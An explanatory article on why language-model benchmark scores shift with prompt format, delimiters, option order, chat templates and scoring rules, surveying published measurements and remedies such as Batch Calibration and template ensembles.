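# Prompt format as an explanation for reported differences between language models and methods

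## What can change in a prompt while the question stays the same

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, which may be a model, a further-trained version of that model, or a model with some method or safety measure added. The gap between two systems is the difference in their scores on the same questions.

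A language model takes in text, so someone has to turn each question into a prompt, the whole text that the model receives. There are many ways to do this. Here is one:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. oxygen
B. nitrogen
C. argon
D. carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

And here is another:

```
Question - Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
(I) oxygen
(II) nitrogen
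(III) argon
(IV) carbon dioxide
Answer -
```

The prompts have the same question and the same options in the same order, and differ only in the option labels and the separators after "Question" and "Answer". The template is the fixed part of a prompt, into which an evaluator inserts each new question. Its format consists of the features that carry no meaning, such as spacing, separators, capitalization and option labels.

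A student would hardly notice the difference between two equivalent formats of the same question, but some language models are much more sensitive to it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy differences of up to 76 points between equivalent formats for one model, LLaMA-2-13B.

Suppose one laboratory reports 71% for its model under the first template and another reports 68% for its own model under the second. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the three-point difference comes from the models, the templates or both. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores that different sources published for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. In Meta's model card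 for Llama 3, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources put 25 solved examples in the prompt, but only the model card's prompt listed the answer options. The newer model therefore leads by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11 in the model card.

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) raises the same concern about prompting methods. Researchers who propose a new method often test it on templates they chose themselves, which differ from those in the rival method's paper. Part of a reported improvement may therefore come from the template.

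### From question to score

The evaluator starts with a question, its options and the correct answer, and inserts the question into the template. The evaluator may put an instruction before the question, such as to answer with the letter of the correct option, and may also add few-shot examples, which are solved questions written in the same template. A delimiter, often a blank line, separates one example from the next.

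A base model has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and responses, so it tends to answer a request instead of just continuing it.

In that further training, requests usually come inside a chat template, which uses special tokens and role markers to show where the user's text starts and where the reply should begin. Many templates also have a place for a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. An evaluator can use the template or send the prompt without it.

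A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Gu and colleagues point out that most tokenizers produce one token for a letter at the start of a line and a different one for the same letter after a space. If the option list has "B" at the start of a line and the answer slot calls for "B" after a space, the two labels are different tokens. Gu and colleagues add a space before each label in the list so that the two match.

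From here there are two main routes to a score. The first is probability ranking, which takes as the model's answer whichever allowed option the model finds most probable. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, spell out the calculation. For a prompt $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ made of tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$,

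$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and picks the option with the largest sum. Longer answers tend to score lower, because each extra token adds a negative number. Suppose "nitrogen" is one token with log-probability −1.5, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with log-probabilities −1.2 and −0.4. The sums are −1.5 and −1.6, so the evaluator picks nitrogen. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives −1.5 and −0.8, so the evaluator picks carbon dioxide instead. Some evaluators use the raw sum, some divide it by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes, and others compare it with the log-probability of the same answer without the question.

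Evaluators also have to decide which strings to rank. In the format Gu and colleagues call the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator ranks their labels. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator ranks the full answers by trying each one in the empty slot. Biderman and colleagues describe a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options but the evaluator ranks the full answers. The multiple-choice and cloze formulations use the same question and answer key, but they are not quite the same task. A person given the cloze version would see an open question, and "none of the above" would make no sense as a reply.

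In the second route, the model writes a response, for example by greedy decoding, which *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) defines as producing text one token at a time and always taking the most probable token. A rule or program then finds the final answer in the text, tidies it and compares it with the answer key, a step called answer extraction. The rule may look for a marked answer line or take the last number in the response. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) reports that three extraction rules gave very different scores to identical text. Verma therefore counts the extraction rule as part of the benchmark.

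The choice between ranking possible answers by probability and matching written answers depends partly on the model. Ranking gives a usable signal even for a base model that cannot yet write a clean answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ranking as the more common choice for evaluation during pretraining, and matching written answers as standard after later training. Many commercial services do not release the probabilities that ranking requires. Partly for that reason, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has its models write their answers.

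A score therefore depends on the template, the examples, the wrapping and the scoring rule as well as the model. Gu and colleagues call a model's ARC-Challenge score "generally uninterpretable" when it is reported without these details.

### Four kinds of variation

The first kind of change is in format. "Question:" may become "QUESTION -", or a newline between two fields may become a space. Seleznyov and colleagues varied six such components, each with 4 to 16 possible values, and still found differences of 8 to 10 points on single tasks for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.

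Option labels are also part of the format, but they are best discussed with option order because the evaluator often scores the label itself. Published prompts write the first label as "A.", as "(A)" or as a letter between tags. Reordering the options keeps their wording but can change the correct label. If nitrogen moves from second place to first, the correct label changes from B to A, and a model's bias towards early or late options affects its score differently. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a pair of Spanish and Catalan benchmarks for social bias, avoids this by putting each candidate answer into its own copy of the prompt, without listing the options, and counting the most probable one as the model's answer. Some lists cannot be freely reordered, because "All of the above" has to come last and "both A and C" no longer refers to the right options if A or C moves.

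Evaluators can vary which few-shot examples they use, how many, and in what order. An unbalanced set, such as five examples with the answers A, A, A, A and B, can suggest a pattern for later answers, so Gu and colleagues choose their examples by hand to avoid this. Order alone can matter a great deal. When Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, one model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This result covers only one model and five orders, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the usual effect. Studies designed to isolate the effect of format, including those of Sclar and colleagues and Seleznyov and colleagues, keep the examples and their order fixed.

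The fourth kind of change is in the wording of the instruction. "Choose the correct option" can become "Which of these is right? Reply with one letter", and for the same benchmark some evaluators include no instruction at all. The largest study that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews, by Mizrahi and colleagues, covered 20 models and 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. Wording still affects newer models. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests six prompt wordings on six models with mathematics problems. One wording was the most accurate on four of the models, but on Qwen3-32B a version inside the chat template did better.

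Studies often mix these kinds of change, which makes their figures hard to compare. Voronov and colleagues build templates from four parts: a phrase that introduces the input, a phrase that introduces the label, a separator between the two, and a delimiter between examples. These parts combine into 216 templates for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify by sentiment. Some templates differ only in whitespace, while others change the wording by replacing "sentiment: positive" with "It was positive." Their figure for sensitivity to templates therefore covers more than Sclar and colleagues' figure for sensitivity to format, so neither is a replication of the other.

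### A grammar of formats

To sample formats fairly, a researcher needs a rule that fixes which ones count as the same. Sclar and colleagues wrote theirs as a small grammar. Its basic unit is a field with three parts: a descriptor, such as "Question"; a separator, such as a colon and a space; and a text slot that takes the content. In symbols,

$$B_1(d, s, f) = f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle,$$

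where $d$ is the descriptor, $s$ the separator and $f$ a function that may change the descriptor's capitals and nothing else. A second rule joins fields with a connecting string $c$, which can be a space, a newline or something like a pair of vertical bars:

$$B_2(X_1, \dots, X_n, c) = X_1\, c\, X_2\, c \cdots c\, X_n.$$

A third rule joins items into a list. Each item has a label made of an optional descriptor ("Option"), a numbering style (Arabic numerals, letters, Roman numerals) and a wrapper (a full stop, brackets), followed by a separator and a text slot. One minor rule allows a text slot with no descriptor, and another allows a descriptor with no text slot, such as a line that reads only "Options:".

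The first atmosphere prompt takes four steps to build.

1. Take the descriptor "Question", a colon and a space as separator, and leave the capitals alone. This gives the field `Question: <text>`.
2. Make a list of four items with no descriptor, capital letters for numbering, a full stop as wrapper and one space as separator. Its first item is `A. <text>`, and newlines join the items.
3. Make a second field with the descriptor "Answer" and the same separator as in step 1. Its text slot stays empty for the question that the model has to answer.
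4. Join the question field, the list and the answer field with newlines.

The second prompt comes out of the same steps with three substitutions.

| Component | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | Question, Answer | Question, Answer |
| Separator after a descriptor | colon, space | space, hyphen, space |
| Numbering style | capital letters | Roman numerals |
| Wrapper | full stop | round brackets |
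| String between fields | newline | newline |

Sclar and colleagues treat two formats as equivalent if the same grammar rules build both, their descriptors are the same apart from capitalization, and their parts are themselves equivalent. Separators, joining strings, numbering styles and wrappers can differ. The two atmosphere prompts are equivalent under this rule. Replacing "Question:" with "Q:" would make them non-equivalent because it changes the descriptor. Adding a line that reads "Options:" to one of them would do the same because it changes the structure.

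Other restrictions keep the resulting formats natural. Something must separate a descriptor from its text. If a single space joins two fields, neither may contain a newline as its separator. Separators that match in the original format must change together, which is why the hyphen follows both "Question" and "Answer" above.

Sclar and colleagues build each prompt from an instruction, then few-shot examples, then the open question, all in one format. If the instruction mentions the answer labels, it changes when they do. For example, in a task where the model must say which of two words comes first in a sentence, the labels might change from A and B to I and II. "A or B" in the instruction then becomes "I or II", and the answer in the solved example changes from "B" to "II".

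The rule is deliberately strict about wording. Sclar and colleagues note that descriptors could vary by synonym, but they change only capitalization to ensure that the meaning stays the same. The grammar therefore leaves out many prompts that anyone would call the same.

The grammar only loosely restricts formats to what a person would plausibly write. Its separators come from human-written prompts, and it can reproduce the formats of more than 100 existing tasks, but a random combination of ordinary parts can still look odd. One format in the experiments, which few users would type, puts three colons after each descriptor and a semicolon after each field.

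Occasionally, two formats that the grammar treats as equivalent are not. For example, a question about how many moons Mars has might offer the options 4, 1 and 2. If the options are labelled with letters, the correct answer is C, but if they are labelled 1, 2 and 3, a reply of "2" could mean either the right number of moons or the label of a wrong option. The grammar assumes that numbering style doesn't affect meaning, which is nearly always true, but the content of a question can make it matter.

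### Hard cases of "same meaning"

Once variation goes beyond format, no grammar settles the matter.

A paraphrase can change the task by narrowing it. For example, "Decide whether this comment is offensive" and "Decide whether this comment contains an insult" call for the same answer on most comments, but not on one that is cruel without insulting anybody. A model that follows the second instruction faithfully will lose points on such comments if the answer key was written for the first, but this doesn't show that the model is fragile. A sensible check is to look for items on which a careful person would change their answer after reading the new wording. If there are any, the paraphrase has changed the task, however similar the two sentences look.

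Automating this check is awkward because, as Biderman and colleagues explain, the best automated tools for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing are the models that researchers want to evaluate. They are mainly concerned with grading answers, but the problem also applies to checking paraphrased instructions.

A second hard case is an added request to reason step by step. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) summarises early work showing that solved examples with intermediate steps could raise accuracy substantially (Wei and colleagues, 2022), and that a short trigger phrase could bring out such reasoning without any examples (Kojima and colleagues, 2022). The correct answer is still that the atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, so in one sense the question has not changed. But a person would take the longer prompt as a request to show their working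 as well, and a model's working is part of how it produces the answer. It seems fair to say that the question is the same but the permitted effort differs. That difference is the treatment in a comparison of reasoning prompts, but a confound in a comparison of two models when only one received the request.

The scoring rule can also prevent a model from following an instruction to write out its reasoning. If the evaluator ranks the option labels immediately after "Answer:", the model has no chance to write anything before it is scored.

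In the third case, where the system message is removed, whether the question stays the same depends on what the message said. If it said only that the model is a helpful assistant, the question is unchanged for a human reader. The system message in *INCLUDE-2.0* names the country that the question comes from, allows the model to reason first, and requires the final letter inside an answer tag. Without it, a question about local law or custom may lack the fact needed to answer it, and a correct reply may lack the tag that the extraction program looks for. *INCLUDE-2.0* acknowledges that its set-up may mix knowledge of a region with skill at following instructions, but argues that a modern model should at least be able to follow such an instruction. That is reasonable, but part of any gap between two models on this benchmark could then come from how reliably they use the tag. Removing a system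 message that tells a model which requests to decline changes the task even more clearly, and so changes what any safety score measures.

Leaving out the chat template doesn't change what the prompt asks, because the template only wraps the question. But an instruction-tuned model learned to answer prompts inside that template. Papers differ on whether to use one. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* puts the prompt inside each instruction-tuned model's own template. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a multilingual test of everyday knowledge, runs its main experiments without chat templates because some of its models had none, and reports the results with templates separately.

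Using the chat template doesn't guarantee a valid score, either. Verma tested one set of weights on MMLU and got between 75% and 77% under three set-ups, but 21% under a fourth. The fourth used the chat template but ranked the answer letters at the first position after it, where the letter did not reliably belong. The corresponding loss was 12.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 on Mistral 7B.

An evaluator comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can give both models the same text, which leaves the instruction-tuned model without its usual chat template, or give each model the format that suits it, which makes the prompts differ. Neither option is neutral, so the paper should report which one was used.

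These cases suggest that two prompts are equivalent when a competent person would take them to ask for the same thing, with the same information available, the same answers counted as right, and the same form of answer required. Models' own behaviour cannot be the standard, because if prompts were equivalent only when models answered them alike, models could never be sensitive to differences between equivalent prompts. People will disagree about some cases, as they might over "offensive" and "insult", so the reliability of a paraphrase study depends on how well it checks its paraphrases. Even when two prompts ask the same question, they may not both be fair ways to measure a given model, as the chat template shows.

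### Reruns and attacks

Prompt variation is easy to confuse with randomness in the model's output. A model that samples each token at random according to its probabilities can give different answers to an identical prompt. Biderman and colleagues show that a single run can mislead. Their plot of several models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, supports quite different conclusions once it shows confidence intervals from ten runs. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the sampling randomness, but the output can still change for other reasons. When Verma changed only the software component that computes attention, one of the model's internal operations, the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts.

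Reruns don't remove the template's effect, however. Ten runs under the first atmosphere template average towards the model's score under that template, and any effect of the colon or the letters is present in all ten. More questions don't help much either, because they only narrow the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind under the same template. Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions from any benchmark with more than 1,500 (MMLU excepted), reasoning that the extra precision would generally be small compared with other sources of variation such as prompt formatting. An error bar from reruns or resampled questions can therefore be correct without indicating whether a gap would survive a change of template.

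Prompts written to defeat a model are different from ordinary changes in format. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold, and some methods search for such text automatically, without requiring it to read like anything a person would write. Sclar and colleagues consider only formats that a non-adversarial user might plausibly choose, and Seleznyov and colleagues also separate harmless inconsistencies of format from directed attacks.

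Measuring prompt sensitivity is not sharply separate from adversarial prompting, because it also involves looking for bad prompts. A system's spread is its highest score minus its lowest over a set of templates, and the search procedure of Sclar and colleagues looks for both extremes. They acknowledge that jailbreaking research shares the technical problem of finding the prompt on which a model does worst. The two differ in which prompts they search. Sensitivity measurement searches plausible formats, so even the worst one it finds is a format that an evaluator could have picked in good faith and used for a published score.

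## How far accuracy moves when only the prompt's form changes

To find out how much a system depends on its template, an evaluator scores it on the same questions under several templates and looks at how far apart the scores lie. One measure is the spread, the highest score minus the lowest. Another is the standard deviation, which uses every score. If the accuracies under $n$ templates are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, with mean $\bar{a}$, it is

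$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar{a})^2}.$$

Suppose a model scores 62%, 64%, 65%, 65% and 69% under five templates. Its spread is 7 points and its standard deviation is 2.3. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it is a good measure of how badly an unlucky choice of template could mislead, but a poor measure of how much accuracy usually varies between templates.

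### Why spreads from different studies are hard to compare

Adding a template can widen the spread between the highest and lowest scores but can never narrow it, so studies that try more templates tend to report larger spreads for the same model. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of templates.

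| Number of templates | Expected spread, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 4.1 |
| 320 | 5.8 |

A model with a standard deviation of 2 points would show a spread of about 6 points in a study with 10 templates, 8 points with 30 and almost 12 with 320.

The multiples are a useful check, even though real scores don't follow the normal curve exactly. Seleznyov and colleagues report both figures for four models, using 10 formats, and the average spread is 3.0 to 3.3 times the average standard deviation. If a study's ratio is much higher than the one in the table, one or two unusual templates are probably responsible.

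The spread in scores across templates also depends on the number of questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, with a 50% chance of being right each time and a new guess under each template. The scores will vary even though no template is better than another. With 1,000 questions, their standard deviation is 1.0 point, so the gap between the best and worst of 10 templates is about 3 points. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is 3.2 points and the gap is about 10.

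Studies also differ in their scoring rules and in which templates they count as reasonable. A fair comparison needs similar templates, similar scoring and either standard deviations or spreads over the same number of templates.

### The 2023 measurements

Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions. For each task, they sampled 10 formats from their grammar and tested open LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with one or five few-shot examples. The median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting and at least 9 points in every Falcon setting.

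The paper's best-known figure, a 76-point difference for LLaMA-2-13B, is about ten times the median. It shows how large the difference can be on an unusual task, but is little help in estimating the difference on a typical one.

Most single changes to a format also have little effect on accuracy, but a few have a large one. When Sclar and colleagues made single changes at random across all 53 tasks and scored by probability ranking, only 11% of the changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. But in one task, where the model sorts short passages by the type of stereotype they involve, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

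They then searched 320 formats per task on two larger models. A compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, and a quarter of its tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

GPT-3.5 was probably much less sensitive to format than the open models, even though its spread of 6.4 points is close to the earlier median of 7.5. The 6.4 points were measured over 320 formats, which under the normal approximation corresponds to about 3.4 points over 10. The same conversion takes LLaMA-2-70B from 17.1 points to about 9, so it was probably not the outlier it appears to be. The conversion is rough because the figures are medians over tasks and the scores on some tasks are far from normal. The scoring also differed, because GPT-3.5 had to write an answer that matched the expected one, a rule that gave the open models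 larger spreads than ranking did.

Even testing 10 formats understates the range of accuracy an evaluator could see. Sclar and colleagues estimate that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

### Finding the best and worst format cheaply

Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions takes 800,000 evaluations for a single task. Most of these are unnecessary because the spread depends only on the best and worst formats. FormatSpread, the search procedure of Sclar and colleagues, avoids many of them by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Each format is a machine, and each play tests it on a small batch of questions.

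The procedure uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each format it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible accuracies from 0 to 1 that becomes narrower as results come in. The search goes like this:

1. Start every format with the same curve, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. Draw one random accuracy from each format's curve.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a batch of questions that it has not yet been tested on.
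4. Add the right and wrong answers to that format's curve, and return to step 2.
5. After half the budget, keep all the results and search for the worst format in the same way, now picking the lowest draw each time.

In symbols, a format with $S_i$ correct answers out of $N_i$ gets the draw

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\; \beta + N_i - S_i),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the starting curve. Sclar and colleagues fix $\beta$ at 5 and choose $\alpha$ to give the right centre. If the original format scores 60%, then $\alpha$ is 7.5.

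Suppose one format gets 15 of its first 20 questions right and another gets 8. Their curves then have means of 69% and 48%. The weaker format will rarely produce the highest draw, so the search for the best format tests it on few further questions. An untested format still has a wide curve around 60%, so it will sometimes produce the highest draw and be tested.

With a budget of 51,200 evaluations, the search found two formats whose accuracy gap, measured on all the data, was within 1 point of the full spread across all 320 formats. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another bandit rule came within 11. Because the gaps are measured on all the data, a search that misses the most or least accurate format makes the reported spread too small.

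A more obvious method would be to start from one format and keep any change that helps. This works only if similar formats have similar accuracies. To check, Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along 32.4% of the chains in multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% in other tasks. Three scores in random order would rise or fall steadily 33.3% of the time, so the effect of one change barely predicts whether the next will raise or lower accuracy.

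### Example order and option position

Lu and colleagues (2022) showed early on that reordering the same few-shot examples can change accuracy a great deal, and that the best order for one model is often not the best for another. The effect may fade with very long prompts, since Bertsch and colleagues (2024) found that models given hundreds of examples were much less sensitive to their order. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises both findings.

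The position of the correct option affects accuracy if a model tends to pick one position. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly wherever the correct option appears, and picks the first option on the rest. The same model scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, 100% if they always come first, and 60% if they never do.

*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, varies option order and four other features of the prompt: the option labels, the separator between options, the wording of the instruction, and whether the prompt includes five examples or none. It applies the resulting templates, more than 6,500 in all, to 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, using Llama, OLMo and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

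The accuracy of an OLMo model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, ranged from 1% to 99% across several thousand prompt templates. Chance can't explain a range that large. With 100 questions, it produces a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the range across that many templates would be less than 40 points. Option order is a more plausible cause, because one of the orders always puts the correct option first. A model that nearly always chose the first option would score close to 100% under that order, and close to 0% under any order that never put the correct option there. If option order is the cause, the range mostly reflects the model's preference for a position, not the effect of punctuation.

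Averages over many templates are more informative than these extremes. Habba and colleagues averaged the scores of all the templates that shared an instruction wording, and Mistral's accuracy still differed by 8% between wordings.

They also compared each benchmark's original instructions with the average over all the variants. In 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above that average with the original instructions. If the scores with the original instructions were random draws from a normal distribution, we would expect this in about 9 subjects. The subjects aren't independent, since they share much of their template, but the result suggests that the published template often gives Mistral a higher score than the average variant does.

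### One character between examples

Su and colleagues changed only the delimiter between few-shot examples. They tried the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on four instruction-tuned open models. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives each model's spread in points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

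| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 (3.7) | 5.8 (1.2) | 29.1 (6.7) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 (4.1) | 2.6 (0.6) | 40.0 (9.8) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 (6.0) | 10.5 (1.8) | 16.4 (2.9) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 (5.7) | 1.8 (0.4) | 5.1 (1.0) |

The 23.5 figure for Qwen is slightly too low because the full results include a lower score, for the dollar sign, which raises the spread to 25.0.

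The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Qwen's accuracy varies by more than 20 points on MMLU but by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge, with the same 30 characters. A paper that reported only MMLU would make the effect look much larger than one that reported only ARC-Challenge.

With 30 templates, we would expect a spread of about 4.1 standard deviations. Gemma's spread on ARC-Challenge is 6.0 standard deviations because its accuracy was 69.7% with the newline and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the other 29 characters. Its spread on CommonsenseQA is 5.7 standard deviations because its accuracy was only 65.0% with the question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other characters. In both cases, leaving out that one character reduces the spread to about 2.5 percentage points.

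GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, at 45.6 points, which is 5.2 times its standard deviation of 8.8. Two of the 30 characters account for about three quarters of the variance. Accuracy was 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28. Excluding the question mark reduces the spread to 29.7 points, and excluding both reduces it to 17.6, with a standard deviation of 4.1.

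GPT-4o's spread is nearly three times that of Llama 3.1 70B, but Su and colleagues describe it as nearly three times that of the open models in general. Without the two worst characters, GPT-4o's spread is 17.6 points, which is still large but similar to the other models' spreads. The two bad scores may also have more to do with scoring than with knowledge, since GPT-4o had to write its answers and the original extraction rule had failed on them, so Su and colleagues wrote their own rule.

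Whether these spreads matter for published comparisons depends on which delimiters people use. In this test, the chosen character replaces the whole break between two examples, so unless it is a newline, the next question starts on the same line as the last answer. Su and colleagues argue that ordinary users face such choices, which seems right for someone typing a quick prompt into a chat window. An evaluator who always starts a new example on a new line, as most published templates do, would avoid most of this variation. The results are therefore better evidence of how badly a careless prompt can do than of how much accuracy usually differs between two laboratories' templates.

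Su and colleagues recommend the newline and the exclamation mark, which did well on the open models, but both scored below average on GPT-4o. That model averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, compared with 67.1% for the newline and 61.0% for the exclamation mark, its third-worst result.

They also suggest telling the model which character separates the examples. This raised average accuracy for all three models they tried it on. On MMLU, Qwen went from 49.7% to 63.9%. But it didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to the choice of delimiter. The MMLU spreads were still between 15.7 and 17.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, the spread fell from 40 points to 18 for Llama 3.1 70B but rose from 29 to 46 for the 8B model, because accuracy rose far more with some delimiters than with others.

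### Newer models and remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues found the smallest spreads in the largest models they tested. Across 10 tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the two large models' spreads reached 8 to 10 points on single tasks, which is enough to hide or create the gap of a few points that papers often report.

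Seleznyov and colleagues also compared remedies on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using 52 of the tasks from the 2023 study. For each model, they tested whether a remedy gave a significantly lower spread than ordinary prompting with two examples.

Batch Calibration did best. It assumes that a template can make a model lean towards one label whatever the question, and tries to subtract that lean. For each label it averages the log-probability over a batch of $B$ questions, and then chooses

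$$\hat{y}^{(i)} = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y \mid x^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x^{(j)})\right].$$

If a template raises the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.8 on every question, the batch average for "Yes" also rises by 0.8, so subtracting the average cancels the effect exactly. The method lowered the spread significantly on six of the eight models, raised average accuracy on all eight, and required almost no extra computation.

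Batch Calibration's weakness is that a label can have a high average probability because it is usually correct, not only because the model is biased toward it. When Seleznyov and colleagues rebuilt the tasks so that one label was right 90% of the time, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than any other method's, because it subtracted part of the correct signal along with the bias. It also works only for classification and needs the model's probabilities.

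Template Ensembles average the model's probabilities for each question over several templates, five in this study. This lowered the spread significantly on four of the eight models, but reduced accuracy. A single template that gives very confident wrong answers can make the averaged prediction wrong.

For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues replaced the averaging with a majority vote, which needs only the written answers and limits a bad template to one vote. Average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and accuracy hardly changed. Spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of task and model. The method requires several answers to every question instead of one.

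Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples from the same tasks in many formats. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread across formats was significantly lower on only one model, higher on one and about the same on six. Adding a penalty for giving different answers under different formats gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than training without the penalty. When the training examples came from an unrelated dataset, accuracy was lower than with ordinary prompting.

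### Whether examples, tuning or size reduce the effect

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They tested 50 open models from six families on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed in small details such as capitals and separators. They found that prompt sensitivity was lower for larger models, for instruction-tuned models and when prompts included examples. It was also lower for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than for models that activate only some of them.

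They measure sensitivity with a score rather than the spread. To compute it, they mask every combination of words in a question and its options, and calculate how much each contributes to the model's preference for the right answer. The score is the average relative change in the larger contributions when the template changes. It runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when every contribution vanishes or reverses. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Many of these contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. Models with higher scores gave less consistent answers across templates, but the score can't be converted into points of accuracy.

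Studies seem to disagree on whether few-shot examples make accuracy less sensitive to prompt format. Habba and colleagues found that five examples consistently narrowed the range of scores compared with none, although the range stayed above 20 points on every dataset they plotted and hardly narrowed on some, such as the social-reasoning test Social IQa. Sclar and colleagues found no such narrowing between one example and five on LLaMA-2-70B, where the most sensitive quarter of tasks had spreads of at least 29.2 points with one example and 31.0 with five. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B between two and ten examples of how to classify bank customers' requests, and its accuracy could still range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples.

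These results fit together if most of the benefit comes from the first example. Qin and colleagues found this pattern on most of their models, with smaller reductions from later examples. The comparisons that showed little improvement all started from prompts that already had at least one example. Adding examples also introduces new choices, such as their order and the delimiter between them.

Instruction tuning seems to reduce sensitivity to prompt format but not eliminate it. Nearly every instruction-tuned model that Qin and colleagues tested was less sensitive than its base model. But Sclar and colleagues found large spreads for Falcon 7B both before and after instruction tuning, and all the models in the delimiter table are instruction-tuned.

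The delimiter study also includes a model whose accuracy changed little with the delimiter. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B further on instruction data, once normally and once with random delimiters in the chat template. After both kinds of training, the spread over the 30 characters was between 1 and 2.3 points on all three benchmarks, far below most of the figures for the larger models. Su and colleagues consider the random delimiters a failure because they brought no consistent gain. Without the same model's scores before this training, we can't tell whether the training caused the small spread.

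The evidence on model size is the most mixed. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude from the low spreads of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 that scale improves robustness. Those models differ from the small open ones in training as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Comparing two sizes of Llama 3.1 is a cleaner test. Going from 8B to 70B reduced the spread across delimiters by about 3 points on ARC-Challenge and 2 on MMLU, but increased it by 11 on CommonsenseQA.

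Larger models' scores may vary less across templates partly because their accuracy is already high. A model that scores 97% under its worst template can't have a spread of more than 3 points, even if it is sensitive to punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B averaged only 52% on CommonsenseQA, so its accuracy could still change a lot with the choice of delimiter.

In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, whether larger models were less sensitive to format also depended on the scoring rule. Seleznyov and colleagues tested three families at several sizes. When the answer options were ranked by probability, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats fell from 4 points to 2 between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models, and from 3 to 1.5 between the two Gemma 2 models. When the same models wrote out their answers, it rose from 6 to 7 for Qwen and from 14 to 16 for Gemma.

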